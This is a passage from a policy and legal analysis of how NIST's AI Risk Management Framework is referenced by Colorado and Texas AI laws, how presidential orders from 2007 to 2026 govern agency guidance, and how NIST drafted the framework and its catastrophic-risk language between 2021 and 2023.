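Colorado went further than the FTC by writing the AI RMF into a statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. It required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from that discrimination, and it referred to NIST in three places.

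Companies that used high-risk systems needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the "latest version" of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework. A company could also defend itself against the state attorney general by showing that it had found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an alternative framework. One way to find the violation was adversarial testing, as NIST defined or used the term, so NIST's definitions could also affect a case.

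An alternative framework counted only if it was roughly as strict as the Colorado law or stricter, or if the attorney general chose to approve it. The legislature set no such condition for the AI RMF in the defense, so a version weakened by NIST would still have qualified automatically, though a company would also have needed to meet the ISO standard.

A company is now unlikely ever to use this defense. The legislature delayed the law until June 30, 2026, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new bill had broad bipartisan support. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored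 both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them, and lets people ask for corrections and, where commercially reasonable, human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the bill drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management program and the affirmative defenses. Colorado therefore had much less need for a federal document defining what the duty and the program required.

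### What Texas actually adopted

Texas's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Fryc describes it as a defense for companies that comply with the AI RMF. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* is worded more narrowly, naming the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile, a 2024 companion to the AI RMF, or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

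Compliance with the Profile is a defense only if the company also discovers the violation through its own internal review. If it learns of the violation through adversarial testing or feedback from someone else, it has a defense without following any framework. Only the state attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Compliance with the Profile will therefore determine the outcome of a case only occasionally.

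The Texas law also presumes that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", unless the state shows otherwise. Yet none of the chapter's prohibitions is written as a duty of reasonable care, and several depend on what the company intended. For example, a company may not develop an AI system intentionally aimed at encouraging people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. A company could be extremely careless about these dangers without breaking that rule.

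Other states have taken up parts of these laws. Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure directs companies to consider standards such as the latest version of the AI RMF, according to the Cato Institute. Fryc also describes a Washington bill that would create a presumption of compliance for companies that follow the AI RMF or the ISO standard. A New York bill would require risk management that conforms to the AI RMF or another standard the state attorney general chooses. Such bills would give NIST's exact wording more weight than it has in Texas.

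### How a federal edit changes a state defense

Suppose the Profile recommends that outside experts test companion chatbots for encouragement of self-harm, but a company selling one in Texas uses only its own staff. Its internal review discovers that one team deliberately designed a feature to push users toward self-harm. The company doesn't fix the problem in time, and the attorney general sues. A court decides that without outside testing the company did not substantially comply with the Profile. The company loses the defense and, if the court finds that the violation could not be fixed, owes between $80,000 and $200,000 per violation.

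If NIST had deleted the recommendation a month before the review, the company would comply with the most recent Profile and the court might not find it liable, even though neither the company's conduct nor the Texas statute had changed. A federal official would then have changed the result of a Texas case without a vote by any Texas legislator. This could happen with other wording soon, since NIST is revising the AI RMF on the White House's instructions.

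If the legislature had named the July 2024 edition instead, neither NIST's deletion nor any improvement would affect the defense. The Texas legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years, so the law could stay out of date for a long time.

Under the Texas law, a federal edit that weakens the Profile also has more effect than one that strengthens it. A company can switch to another recognized framework if NIST makes the Profile stricter, but it can use a weaker version at once. Because the company chooses, the most lenient framework that a court will recognize more or less sets the standard. Colorado's combination of the AI RMF and the ISO standard would have reduced this problem, because NIST could not weaken both.

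The Texas law also doesn't specify which edition counts as the "most recent version" if NIST publishes a new one after the violation but before the company discovers it, or after the discovery but before trial. Ohio addressed a similar problem in its 2018 data breach law, which gives a defense to companies that follow recognized cybersecurity frameworks, including the CSF. When a framework changes, companies have a year to catch up. A year's delay would also give legislators a chance to object to a federal edit before companies had to follow it.

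A state could also require an official to approve each new version before it counts under state law. Colorado's first law went part of the way by letting the attorney general approve additional frameworks, presumably including an older edition of the AI RMF. But the latest edition would still have qualified, so a company could have used it even if it was weaker. A state needs the power to reject new editions if it wants to keep federal changes out of its law.

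### The constitutional objection

State constitutions give the legislature the power to make law. Critics of "latest version" clauses argue that a legislature gives some of this power away when it adopts a text that nobody has written yet. Legislators cannot have read or debated the future text, and no Texas official is responsible to voters for it. State courts have often accepted statutes that adopt an existing federal rule and rejected or narrowed those that adopt its future changes. Judges sometimes save a statute by reading it as a reference to the version that existed when the legislature voted, but the words "most recent version" make that reading hard to justify.

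Defenders reply that the legislature itself made the important choice when it decided that companies with a recognized system for managing risk deserve some protection. It uses NIST's text as an outside fact, much as a pension law might use federal inflation figures. NIST also writes for a national audience and its own purposes, and courts tend to be more tolerant of outside standards that have a use apart from the state law. The legislature can also remove the reference at any time.

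The reply is fairly convincing for Texas. NIST's text affects only a defense there, companies can qualify for that defense in other ways, and the legislature wrote the prohibitions. The law's reference to other recognized frameworks may be more vulnerable, because private organizations write some of them. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a delegation of power to a private foundation that fought cotton pests, and wrote that private delegations are more troubling than public ones.

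The objection would be much stronger against a law that made it illegal to release a model above "NIST's current capability threshold". NIST would be deciding what conduct was illegal in Texas, and could legalize a product overnight by raising the threshold on some test from 10 percentage points to 20. The comparison with inflation figures would not help the law's defenders much, because setting a threshold involves more than measurement.

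A more immediate threat to the Texas law is that the federal government might override it. Governor Greg Abbott anticipated this in a statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025). He wrote that if federal law bars states from enforcing AI rules, state agencies should do what is necessary to protect Texas's federal funding.

### Reasonable care and catastrophic risk

Courts often explain reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the expected harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution reduces the probability without eliminating it, B is compared with L multiplied by the reduction in P.

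A hypothetical developer could spend $50 million on safeguards to stop its model from helping someone cause a $100 billion disaster. If the safeguards reduce the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000, they prevent $100 million of expected loss, and under this test the developer should buy them. If they reduce it by only 1 in 10,000, they prevent $10 million, and the developer can leave them out. The *Wyndham* case involved three break-ins, and there was extensive experience with bad passwords to draw on. Nobody has comparable experience of AI-assisted pandemics, so honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

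The AI RMF lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Version 1.0 does advise organizations to stop developing or deploying a system where "catastrophic risks are present". A lawyer for victims would quote that sentence, but it doesn't specify what probability or test result is enough for a risk to count as present.

The FTC can act on an injury that is merely likely, whereas an ordinary negligence suit usually comes after the harm, when the damage may be far more than the developer could pay. In *LabMD*, the Commission reasoned that a large enough injury can make a practice unfair even at low probability. That reasoning would fit catastrophic risk well, but the Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether it was correct. Even if it is, the FTC would still need an order specific enough to enforce. Such an order might forbid the developer to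 release a model without certain safeguards if it scores above a certain level on a named test, and someone would have to supply the test, the level and the safeguards.

The Texas law would be little help in a case of misuse. It focuses on what the developer intended, and it also bars liability if "another person uses" the developer's system in a way the chapter prohibits. That exception covers most cases in which a stranger uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack.

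For now, a court could most easily use the developer's own risk threshold. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Fryc notes that the California and New York laws also require developers to disclose how they use outside standards, but refer to those standards only in general terms, so an edit by NIST would affect those laws less directly. If a developer publishes a threshold and then quietly ignores it, the FTC can argue that the developer deceived the public, as it argued Wyndham did with the security promises in its privacy policy. A developer can avoid this risk by publishing a very high or vague threshold.

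## Presidential orders controlling agency guidance documents, 2007 to 2026

The procedure officials must follow before editing NIST's guidance matters if an edit can help decide a lawsuit. The Administrative Procedure Act requires almost no procedure for guidance, so presidents since 2007 have written their own rules and repeatedly canceled each other's. They wrote these rules mostly with regulators in mind, and whether they cover NIST, which regulates almost nobody, depends on a few words in the definitions.

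### Bush's rules of 2007

On January 18, 2007, George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13422. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices*, it was the first order to require White House review of significant guidance. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB that already reviewed major regulations, would conduct the reviews. OMB issued detailed procedures the same day in its own *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007).

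OMB's definition of guidance covered any agency statement "of general applicability and future effect" that interprets a law or regulation, or that states a policy on a legal or technical matter. It excluded regulations and the formal steps toward issuing them. "Future effect" included the effects of people voluntarily following an agency's advice. Advice on designing, testing and assessing products counted as guidance, but "solely scientific research" did not. An agency could summarize a particular study's methods and conclusions without producing a guidance document, even if it later based guidance on that study.

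Most of the duties applied only to "significant" guidance, meaning guidance that could reasonably be expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, materially harm a sector or public safety, interfere with another agency's work, change the budgetary impact of federal benefits, or raise new issues arising from legal mandates or the President's priorities. A senior official had to approve each such document. The agency had to list it online, accept requests to change or withdraw it, and avoid words such as "must" except when describing an existing legal duty. The agency had to publish a draft, take comments and respond to them only if the guidance was "economically significant".

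The exemptions covered speeches, grant solicitations, military and foreign affairs guidance, and internal guidance addressed only to other federal agencies. An agency head could add categories in consultation with OIRA.

In one example, OMB reasoned that if an agency announced the conditions under which it believed a product was unsafe, companies and governments might change their behavior enough to cause a large economic effect, even though nobody had to comply. By the same reasoning, a NIST document giving developers a capability threshold, the test score at which a model is considered dangerous, could easily be economically significant.

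Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009. In March, OMB told agencies that OIRA would still review significant guidance, and it left the Bulletin in place.

### A portal, and guidance that could lapse

On October 9, 2019, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13891, *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (Federal Register, 2019). The order kept most of the 2007 definition but made an important change for NIST by requiring that the agency intend its statement to affect "the behavior of regulated parties".

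Agencies had until February 28, 2020, to put all their guidance in a searchable online database. Any document they left out lapsed, and they could rely on rescinded documents only to establish historical facts. Until June 27, 2020, agencies could restore an omitted document by adding it to the database. After that, they had to follow the full procedure for new guidance.

Trump also required every guidance document to state that it did not bind the public, unless a law or contract made it binding, and let the public petition for changes. Agencies had to accept comments on significant guidance for at least 30 days and respond to major concerns, whereas the 2007 Bulletin had required comment only on economically significant documents. OIRA had to review significant guidance, and the agency's head or a component head appointed by the President had to approve it personally.

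The order did not apply to military, foreign affairs, national security or homeland security functions, though it did cover some guidance on procurement and trade. It also exempted criminal investigations, Justice Department civil enforcement, and documents that the Freedom of Information Act protects from disclosure. An agency head could set the order aside wherever they judged that applying it would undermine national security.

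Older guidance faced a more political test. OMB could require an agency to justify keeping any document that existed when Trump signed the order. In *Guidance Implementing Executive Order 13891*, Mancini (2019), then OIRA's acting head, told agencies to explain how such a document "aligns with the President's priorities and is net beneficial". The Executive Office of the President would then judge the document on both criteria. An accurate technical document could therefore be found net beneficial and still fail because it did not align with the President's priorities.

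### Commerce keeps a rule after the order is gone

The Department of Commerce opened its portal on the February deadline, according to its *Announcement of Departmental Web Portal for Guidance Documents* (2020). In September it wrote Trump's requirements into a regulation, *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (2020). The regulation covered all the department's bureaus and listed a NIST web page where people could petition for changes to NIST's guidance. The department had to answer petitions within 90 days.

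Joe Biden revoked Order 13891 on his first day in office. He argued that agencies needed "flexibility to use robust regulatory action" against problems such as the pandemic and climate change, according to the White House's *Revocation of Certain Executive Orders Concerning Federal Regulation* (2021). He told agencies to promptly rescind the rules implementing the order and, if they could not do so immediately, to grant whatever exemptions those rules allowed. The Department of the Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency had complied by April 2021, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Agencies Rescind Their Regulations on Promoting the Rule of Law* (2021).

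Commerce took almost four years to remove its rule. It did so on December 18, 2024, explaining in the Federal Register (2024) that the rule deprived it of flexibility in deciding when and how to issue guidance. The rule was therefore still formally in effect when NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023 and released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024. It may have had little practical force in those years, given Biden's instruction to use exemptions.

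Commerce finalized the rule in 2020 and only then invited public comment, and it repealed the rule in 2024 without taking any. Both actions were lawful because agencies don't need public comment to change their internal procedures. A commerce secretary can therefore create or abolish a right to comment on NIST's guidance in a single notice.

### Guidance counted as regulation

Trump revoked Biden's revocation of Order 13891 on January 20, 2025, but OMB evidently did not think this restored the order. In March, OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) cited the 2019 order's definition of significant guidance "when that order was in effect". Trump relied instead on new orders that treat guidance as a kind of regulation.

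President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), on January 31. It requires an agency that issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new one's cost. Its definition of "regulation" covers agency statements "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy" and expressly includes guidance documents. The definition excludes military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions, along with agency organization and personnel. OMB's director must also exempt categories that impose minimal costs, or that the President's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy asks to exempt.

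OMB then narrowed the ten-for-one requirement. A guidance document counts only if it is significant, OIRA has reviewed it, the agency has finalized it, and it imposes costs. Suppose NIST finished AI 800-1, and OIRA found it significant and estimated that it would lead developers to spend $5 million a year on extra testing. Commerce would have to find ten existing regulations to repeal and $5 million in savings. If NIST instead published a new AI RMF that only removed recommendations, the cost would probably be zero and the requirement would not apply.

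The order also gives OMB more direct control. Unless a law requires otherwise, an agency needs the OMB director's written approval to issue a regulation that is missing from the government's published regulatory agenda, and the director controls what goes on that agenda. Read literally, this requirement covers guidance. The AI RMF has some protection because Congress ordered NIST to write and update it, but AI 800-1 has no comparably clear mandate.

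Trump's Executive Order 14219 of February 19, *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (Federal Register, 2025), deals with existing documents. It told agency heads to review all their regulations "for consistency with law and Administration policy" and gave them 60 days to send OIRA a list of those in seven classes. OIRA would then plan with them how to rescind or modify the listed regulations. One class covers regulations that harm the national interest by "significantly and unjustifiably impeding technological innovation". Agencies had to work with their team leads from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative.

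Trump took the definition of guidance in this order from Bush's Order 13422, which Obama had revoked sixteen years earlier. The definition therefore includes policies on technical issues and does not mention regulated parties. The order exempts national security, foreign affairs, immigration, the management of federal employees, and anything else OMB's director chooses.

In May 2025, OMB's *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (Clark, 2025) set out what agencies should consider when testing their regulations against an April memorandum from Trump. In October, OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* let agencies that were removing requirements shorten the steps that earlier executive orders imposed. OIRA reasoned that these steps tended to be less relevant to repeal because presidents had written many of the orders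 to protect particular interests from new regulation.

In 2026, the Department of Transportation reinstated and expanded the formal guidance procedures it had dropped in April 2021, through a rule titled *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures*. The rule applies only to that department, but Commerce could restore its own procedures in the same way.

### Do the orders cover the AI RMF?

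The AI RMF is a statement of general applicability, since NIST wrote it for any organization that builds or uses AI. Whether it counts as a guidance document under each order depends on the rest of that order's definition.

| Rule | Deciding words | Is the AI RMF covered? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's 2007 Bulletin | A policy on a "technical issue"; voluntary compliance counts as an effect | Probably, but whether it is "significant" is unclear |
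| Order 13891 and Commerce's 2020 rule | Intended to affect "regulated parties" | Unclear |
| Order 14192 | "Designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy" | Probably under the order's text; under OMB's narrower reading, only if OIRA reviews a new version and finds it significant and costly |
| Order 14219 | Same definition as in 2007 | Probably |

The scientific research exemption in the 2007 Bulletin does not cover the AI RMF, because NIST recommends practices in it and does not just report findings. The exemption would probably cover a CAISI report on how a particular model performed in a test. If NIST then advised developers to add safeguards to models that scored above a certain level, that advice would be guidance. OMB's line between research and guidance roughly matches the line between measuring a dangerous ability and deciding how much of it is acceptable.

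Order 13891 is harder to apply. The AI RMF arguably fell outside it because NIST does not regulate AI developers, so they are not "regulated parties" in relation to NIST. The disclaimer that Mancini prescribed supports this reading. In it, agencies were to state that their guidance was meant only to clarify existing requirements or agency policies, and the AI RMF does not clarify any requirement that binds private companies.

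But the order does not specify who must regulate, and many users of the AI RMF, such as banks and hospitals, answer to some regulator. Mancini also told agencies estimating a document's impact to count pressure from industry peers or consumers to follow "best practices", and the AI RMF works mostly through such pressure. *New OIRA Guidance on Guidance*, a Yale Journal on Regulation article on the memo, noted how hard it was to distinguish guidance that makes policy from routine guidance.

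It is unclear whether Commerce ever treated the AI RMF as covered. The department evidently thought NIST could issue guidance documents, since it gave NIST a petition page. But the examples in its 2020 rule were a guide to fishing quotas for widow rockfish, a handbook for patent trials and instructions for filing papers in trade cases. Each helps people deal with an office that makes decisions about them, which the AI RMF does not do. The portal doesn't resolve the question either, because NIST published the framework two years after Biden revoked the order that required the portal.

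The absence of the Commerce rule may have made little practical difference in 2023. NIST had already done much of what the rule would have required by taking comments on two drafts and calling the framework voluntary. The main exception was OIRA review, which would have applied only if OIRA found the framework significant.

The more a NIST document such as AI 800-1 concerns biological weapons or cyberattacks, the easier it is to argue that it belongs to a national security function and is exempt. Under Order 13891, the exemption would have removed both White House review and the right to comment. It would also free AI 800-1 from the ten-for-one requirement, so how the administration classified the work would affect how easily NIST could publish it and how much the public could object.

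### The President's power over federal standards

The President's power to disapprove or modify NIST's binding federal standards (FIPS) is more explicit. Under section 11331 of title 40 of the U.S. Code, he must first find that doing so is in the public interest, and the Secretary of Commerce must then carry out his decision immediately. The section sets no technical test for that finding.

The President's power to change these standards does not cover the AI RMF, which is not one of them. He has little need for that power here, since he can have the Secretary of Commerce tell NIST to change the framework. Suppose Commerce set a capability threshold of 10 percentage points in a binding standard for models that federal agencies use. A president who wanted 20 could order the change but would have to publish notice of it. If the threshold were in voluntary guidance instead, an official could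 phone NIST and ask for 20 before NIST published the text.

### Congress's power to disapprove guidance

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by joint resolution. Agencies must send new rules to both chambers and to GAO before the rules take effect. For a limited time afterward, senators cannot filibuster a resolution of disapproval. The resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a later law specifically authorizes it.

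The Act's definition of a rule is broad enough to include some guidance, and Congress and the president can sometimes cancel such guidance years after an agency publishes it. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a bulletin on discrimination in loans that car dealers arrange. It did not send the bulletin to Congress, so the period for disapproving it did not begin. GAO concluded in December 2017 that the bulletin was a rule, and Congress and Trump canceled it in May 2018.

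GAO might decide differently about the AI RMF. The lending bulletin explained how companies could violate an existing law, whereas the AI RMF does not interpret anyone's legal duties. A senator could reply that NIST wrote the framework to carry out a statute and that it prescribes federal policy on AI risk. If Congress disapproved it, the 2020 law would still require a framework, but NIST could not issue a new one much like the version Congress had rejected.

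The Act does little to stop a sitting president from editing guidance for political reasons. If the White House told NIST to delete a section, opponents in Congress might persuade GAO that the new version was a rule, but the president could veto their resolution. The Act is most useful when a new president and Congress want to remove a predecessor's work. Even then, they have to reject the whole document, because the Act doesn't let them strike a single passage.

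### Accountability and the editing of findings

One argument for White House control is that guidance is easy to issue. OMB worried in 2007 that agencies would use it to avoid the work of making regulations, and quoted a federal appeals court's description of how an agency can keep adding guidance until "Law is made, without notice and comment". NIST has no AI regulations to expand in this way, but the concern is still reasonable because states such as Texas give its guidance some legal effect. A company that could lose a legal defense over a sentence in a NIST document has good reason to want to see a draft, comment on it and know which official approved it.

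Supporters made a similar case for the 2025 review. James Broughel called Order 14219 "an important step in the fight against overregulation" in *Executive Order aims to fight overregulation and unlawfulness in federal agencies*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

*The Illegal Trump Scheme to Have Agencies Obliterate Critical Rules and Safeguards* (McNamara, 2025), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the same order a "permission slip" for agencies to strike or ignore any regulation. This somewhat overstates the order's effect on regulations. Trump told agencies to identify and list them, and repealing one still normally takes the full rulemaking procedure. Agencies can withdraw guidance without that procedure, so the criticism fits documents like the AI RMF better than the regulations McNamara was mainly defending.

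OIRA reviews a document as a whole, which is a concern for technical work. Its staff could ask NIST to weaken a recommendation because the administration accepts more risk, which is a legitimate political choice. They could also ask NIST to soften the finding behind the recommendation, and none of the orders forbids that. Outside scientists could notice such a change during a comment period, but only if they can compare what NIST's staff wrote with what NIST published. When OIRA asks for changes to a regulation, the agency is supposed to identify them publicly. Applying that practice clearly to guidance would make it much harder to alter a finding quietly. This weakness in the rules is not evidence that OIRA has altered NIST's AI findings.

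The procedures also do more to slow new guidance than to protect existing guidance. Under Order 13891, an agency had to take public comment for 30 days before issuing a significant guidance document, but could let one lapse by leaving it off a website. Order 14192 requires ten repeals to add a costly recommendation but none to remove one. Keeping thresholds stable would take the opposite protection, such as requiring NIST to give public notice and reasons before it withdraws or cuts significant guidance. A president could impose that requirement by executive order, but the next president could revoke it on the first day in office, as Biden did with Order 13891. Congress could make it last by adding it to the law that requires NIST to write the AI RMF.

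## How the AI Risk Management Framework was written, 2021 to 2023

Congress told NIST to collaborate with other organizations on the AI RMF but did not say how. NIST chose to consult the public, and over 18 months it took comments four times and held three workshops. It published the comments, so outsiders can sometimes trace a phrase in the framework back to the people who asked for it.

### Four rounds of comment

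On July 29, 2021, NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register. NIST promised a "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative process" modeled on its work on the CSF, and said the framework should be voluntary, "non-prescriptive" and compatible with different countries' laws. It gave the public three weeks to reply, then extended the deadline in a second notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). The later stages appear in the timeline on NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) page and in the drafts.

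| What NIST published | Date | Comments due | Related workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | July 29, 2021 | September 15, 2021 | October 19 to 21, 2021 |
| Concept paper | December 13, 2021 | January 25, 2022 | None |
| Initial draft | March 17, 2022 | April 29, 2022 | March 29 to 31, 2022 |
| Second draft | August 18, 2022 | September 29, 2022 | October 18 to 19, 2022 |
| Version 1.0 | January 26, 2023 | None | None |

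The public had about six weeks to comment on the concept paper and on each draft, longer than the 30 days that Trump's 2019 order had required for significant guidance. NIST published version 1.0 about three and a half weeks after Congress's two-year deadline.

NIST said it received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations across private industry, academia, civil society and government. It did not give a figure for each sector in its announcement, so checking whether companies outnumbered everyone else would mean counting them in the published comments.

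The commenters included Amazon Web Services, the consulting firm Avanade, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and several academic and nonprofit groups that worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The agenda for the second workshop (NIST, 2022) lists opening remarks by Alondra Nelson of the White House science office and a panelist from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group.

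### What the framework contains

NIST organized the AI RMF around two lists, the first of which gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its job accurately and consistently; safe; secure and resilient against attacks and failures; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; "privacy-enhanced"; and fair, with harmful bias managed. These aims can conflict, and NIST warned that a highly secure but unfair system is still undesirable.

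The list was different in the initial draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which divided it into three groups. NIST called accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience "technical" characteristics, which developers could measure with standard tests. It called safety, privacy and three others "socio-technical"; for these, people had to use judgment to choose both the measurements and the cutoffs. The third group, guiding principles, contained fairness, accountability and transparency.

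Barrett, Hendrycks and other researchers affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, objected in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) that all three groups required judgment. In the second draft, NIST dropped the grouping and wrote that people must use judgment in setting "precise threshold values" for trustworthiness characteristics in general. This admission is important because NIST is a measurement laboratory, though it had already acknowledged in March that acceptable accuracy depends heavily on context.

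Avanade wrote on its copy of NIST's second draft that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like "a marketing slogan" and that accountability was a property of people and organizations, not of AI systems. NIST kept both terms. Amazon Web Services asked NIST to make clear that its list of characteristics was not complete. The summary of version 1.0 introduces the seven characteristics with the word "include", which Amazon's comment may have prompted.

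The second list has four functions, or kinds of work an organization does to manage risk. Suppose a hospital is considering software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Under Govern, the hospital decides who is responsible for the software and who can switch it off. Under Map, it works out how staff will use the predictions and which patients a mistake could hurt. Under Measure, it tests how many cases the software misses and whether it misses more in some groups of patients. Under Manage, it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, have a nurse check the predictions, or reject the software. Govern continues throughout, and the hospital repeats the other three functions as the software or its patients change.

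### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

If the hospital finds that the software misses 8% of sepsis cases, the AI RMF provides no threshold for judging whether 8% is too many. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST wrote that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Under the framework, the hospital should follow any limit that laws, regulations or professional rules already set. If there is none, it should "define reasonable risk tolerance" itself and document how it manages the risk.

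NIST came closer to discussing thresholds in the initial draft, where a section called "Risk Thresholds" defined them as values that "trigger a response, action, or escalation". The section also noted that some risks call into question whether anyone should build the system at all. NIST did not set any thresholds there either. Barrett and colleagues asked it to provide examples, perhaps from the European Union's draft AI Act, which proposed to ban some uses of AI outright.

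In the second draft, released in August, NIST renamed the section "Risk Tolerance", removed the definition of a threshold and gave no examples. In March it had written that thresholds "should be set through policies and norms" that companies, industries, communities or regulators could establish. In August it wrote only that such policies "can" influence an organization's risk tolerance, so a company reading the later version would have less reason to think that someone else should set the threshold.

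There is a good argument for this restraint. NIST was writing for hospitals, banks, carmakers and software companies, and no single error rate would suit them all. A hospital also knows much more than NIST about what happens on its wards when a prediction is wrong.

The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that could help a stranger make a pathogen. NIST defined risk tolerance mainly as the risk an organization is ready to bear, but the model's developer would bear only a small part of that harm. NIST recognized in its drafts that "society" also has a view of acceptable risk, but left that view to be expressed through legislation and any norms that developed. In January 2023, no federal law set a danger threshold for AI models.

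### The passage on catastrophic risk

NIST's treatment of the most severe harms began with a 2021 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. *Response to the request for Information* urged NIST to deal with "catastrophic or even existential risks to society". The institute wanted the framework to address the combined effect of unlikely but very harmful events, as well as the alignment of advanced AI, meaning whether such systems pursue the goals people intend. One of its examples was a rare safety failure in self-driving cars, which could cause harm on a large scale once the cars were common.

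Three months after comments closed, much of the institute's wording appeared in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). Both texts call for managing the combined risks from "low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems", and both then discuss the alignment of increasingly powerful AI. NIST left out the word "existential" and added "costly outcomes" next to catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute then thanked NIST for its "sensible inclusion" of these ideas in *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022). Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in its *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, asked NIST to keep the proposed framework and "not water it down".

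The March draft omitted the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk. NIST did not tell readers about this omission, though it did tell them that it had left out the concept paper's "implementation tiers" for rating an organization's risk management, and invited comments on whether to restore them. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the passage was missing and asked NIST to restore it, word for word if necessary. They pointed out that NIST's advice on cybersecurity risk already included a category for "catastrophic adverse effect". GovAI, a nonprofit research group in Oxford, also asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society.

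NIST did not restore the passage, but its second draft gave stronger advice than the concept paper, which had only suggested things to consider. Where a system presents the highest risk, including where "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advised that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organization had sufficiently mitigated the risks. In their *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), the Berkeley researchers asked NIST to keep this advice and argued that there was broad agreement on giving the highest risks priority.

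NIST kept this advice in version 1.0 but made two changes that give companies more discretion. First, the advice now applies where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", with catastrophic risk as one example. Since NIST leaves most decisions about acceptable risk to the organization, a developer could argue that it had judged the risk and found it acceptable. Second, NIST changed "mitigated" to "managed". Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but the framework's options for responding to a risk include accepting it. Simply accepting a catastrophic risk would still be hard to square with the text, because the passage is plainly meant to make organizations stop, but the earlier wording would have been harder to dispute.

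Both versions of the passage supply the consequence that a capability threshold would need, but neither supplies a test or a cutoff.

Comments had less effect on how the framework treated misuse. GovAI wanted "Misuse/Abuse" to be a separate characteristic, but NIST did not add it as an eighth. Barrett and colleagues suggested a much smaller change, adding "(or abuse/misuse)" where NIST described resilience against "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model. They repeated the request in September, and version 1.0 contains the phrase "(or abuse or misuse)". NIST did not address misuse at length until AI 800-1.

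### Consultation without a vote

At the launch, NIST director Laurie Locascio said NIST had developed the framework through a "consensus driven, open, and transparent process", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. The web version, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still calls the framework "a consensus resource".

The claim of openness is fairly well supported, since NIST published its drafts and the comments on them, and several changes match what commenters requested. The claim of consensus is harder to defend, because NIST did not ask participants to vote on the text or formally agree to it. NIST's recommended citation for the framework names a single author, Elham Tabassi, the official who coordinated its AI work. That is partly a publishing convention, and she certainly had help, but it reflects who made the final decisions.

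The catastrophic risk passage shows how much freedom NIST's staff had. They took most of its wording from one organization, dropped it three months later without explaining why, and then wrote a stronger version that no commenter appears to have drafted. People who cared about catastrophic risk got more than they could reasonably have expected in March. But they depended on NIST's willingness to listen and could not have stopped it from leaving the subject out.

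Someone defending NIST could reply that consensus means broad acceptance of the result, whatever the procedure. The endorsements NIST released with version 1.0, which included statements from Amazon Web Services and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, are some evidence of that acceptance. But they came from organizations that had already committed to use or promote the framework, so they are a poor guide to how many others objected. Amazon also called the framework "a vital statement of United States policy". This statement has no legal effect, but it supports the view that the AI RMF states a policy and so counts as guidance under the broader presidential orders.

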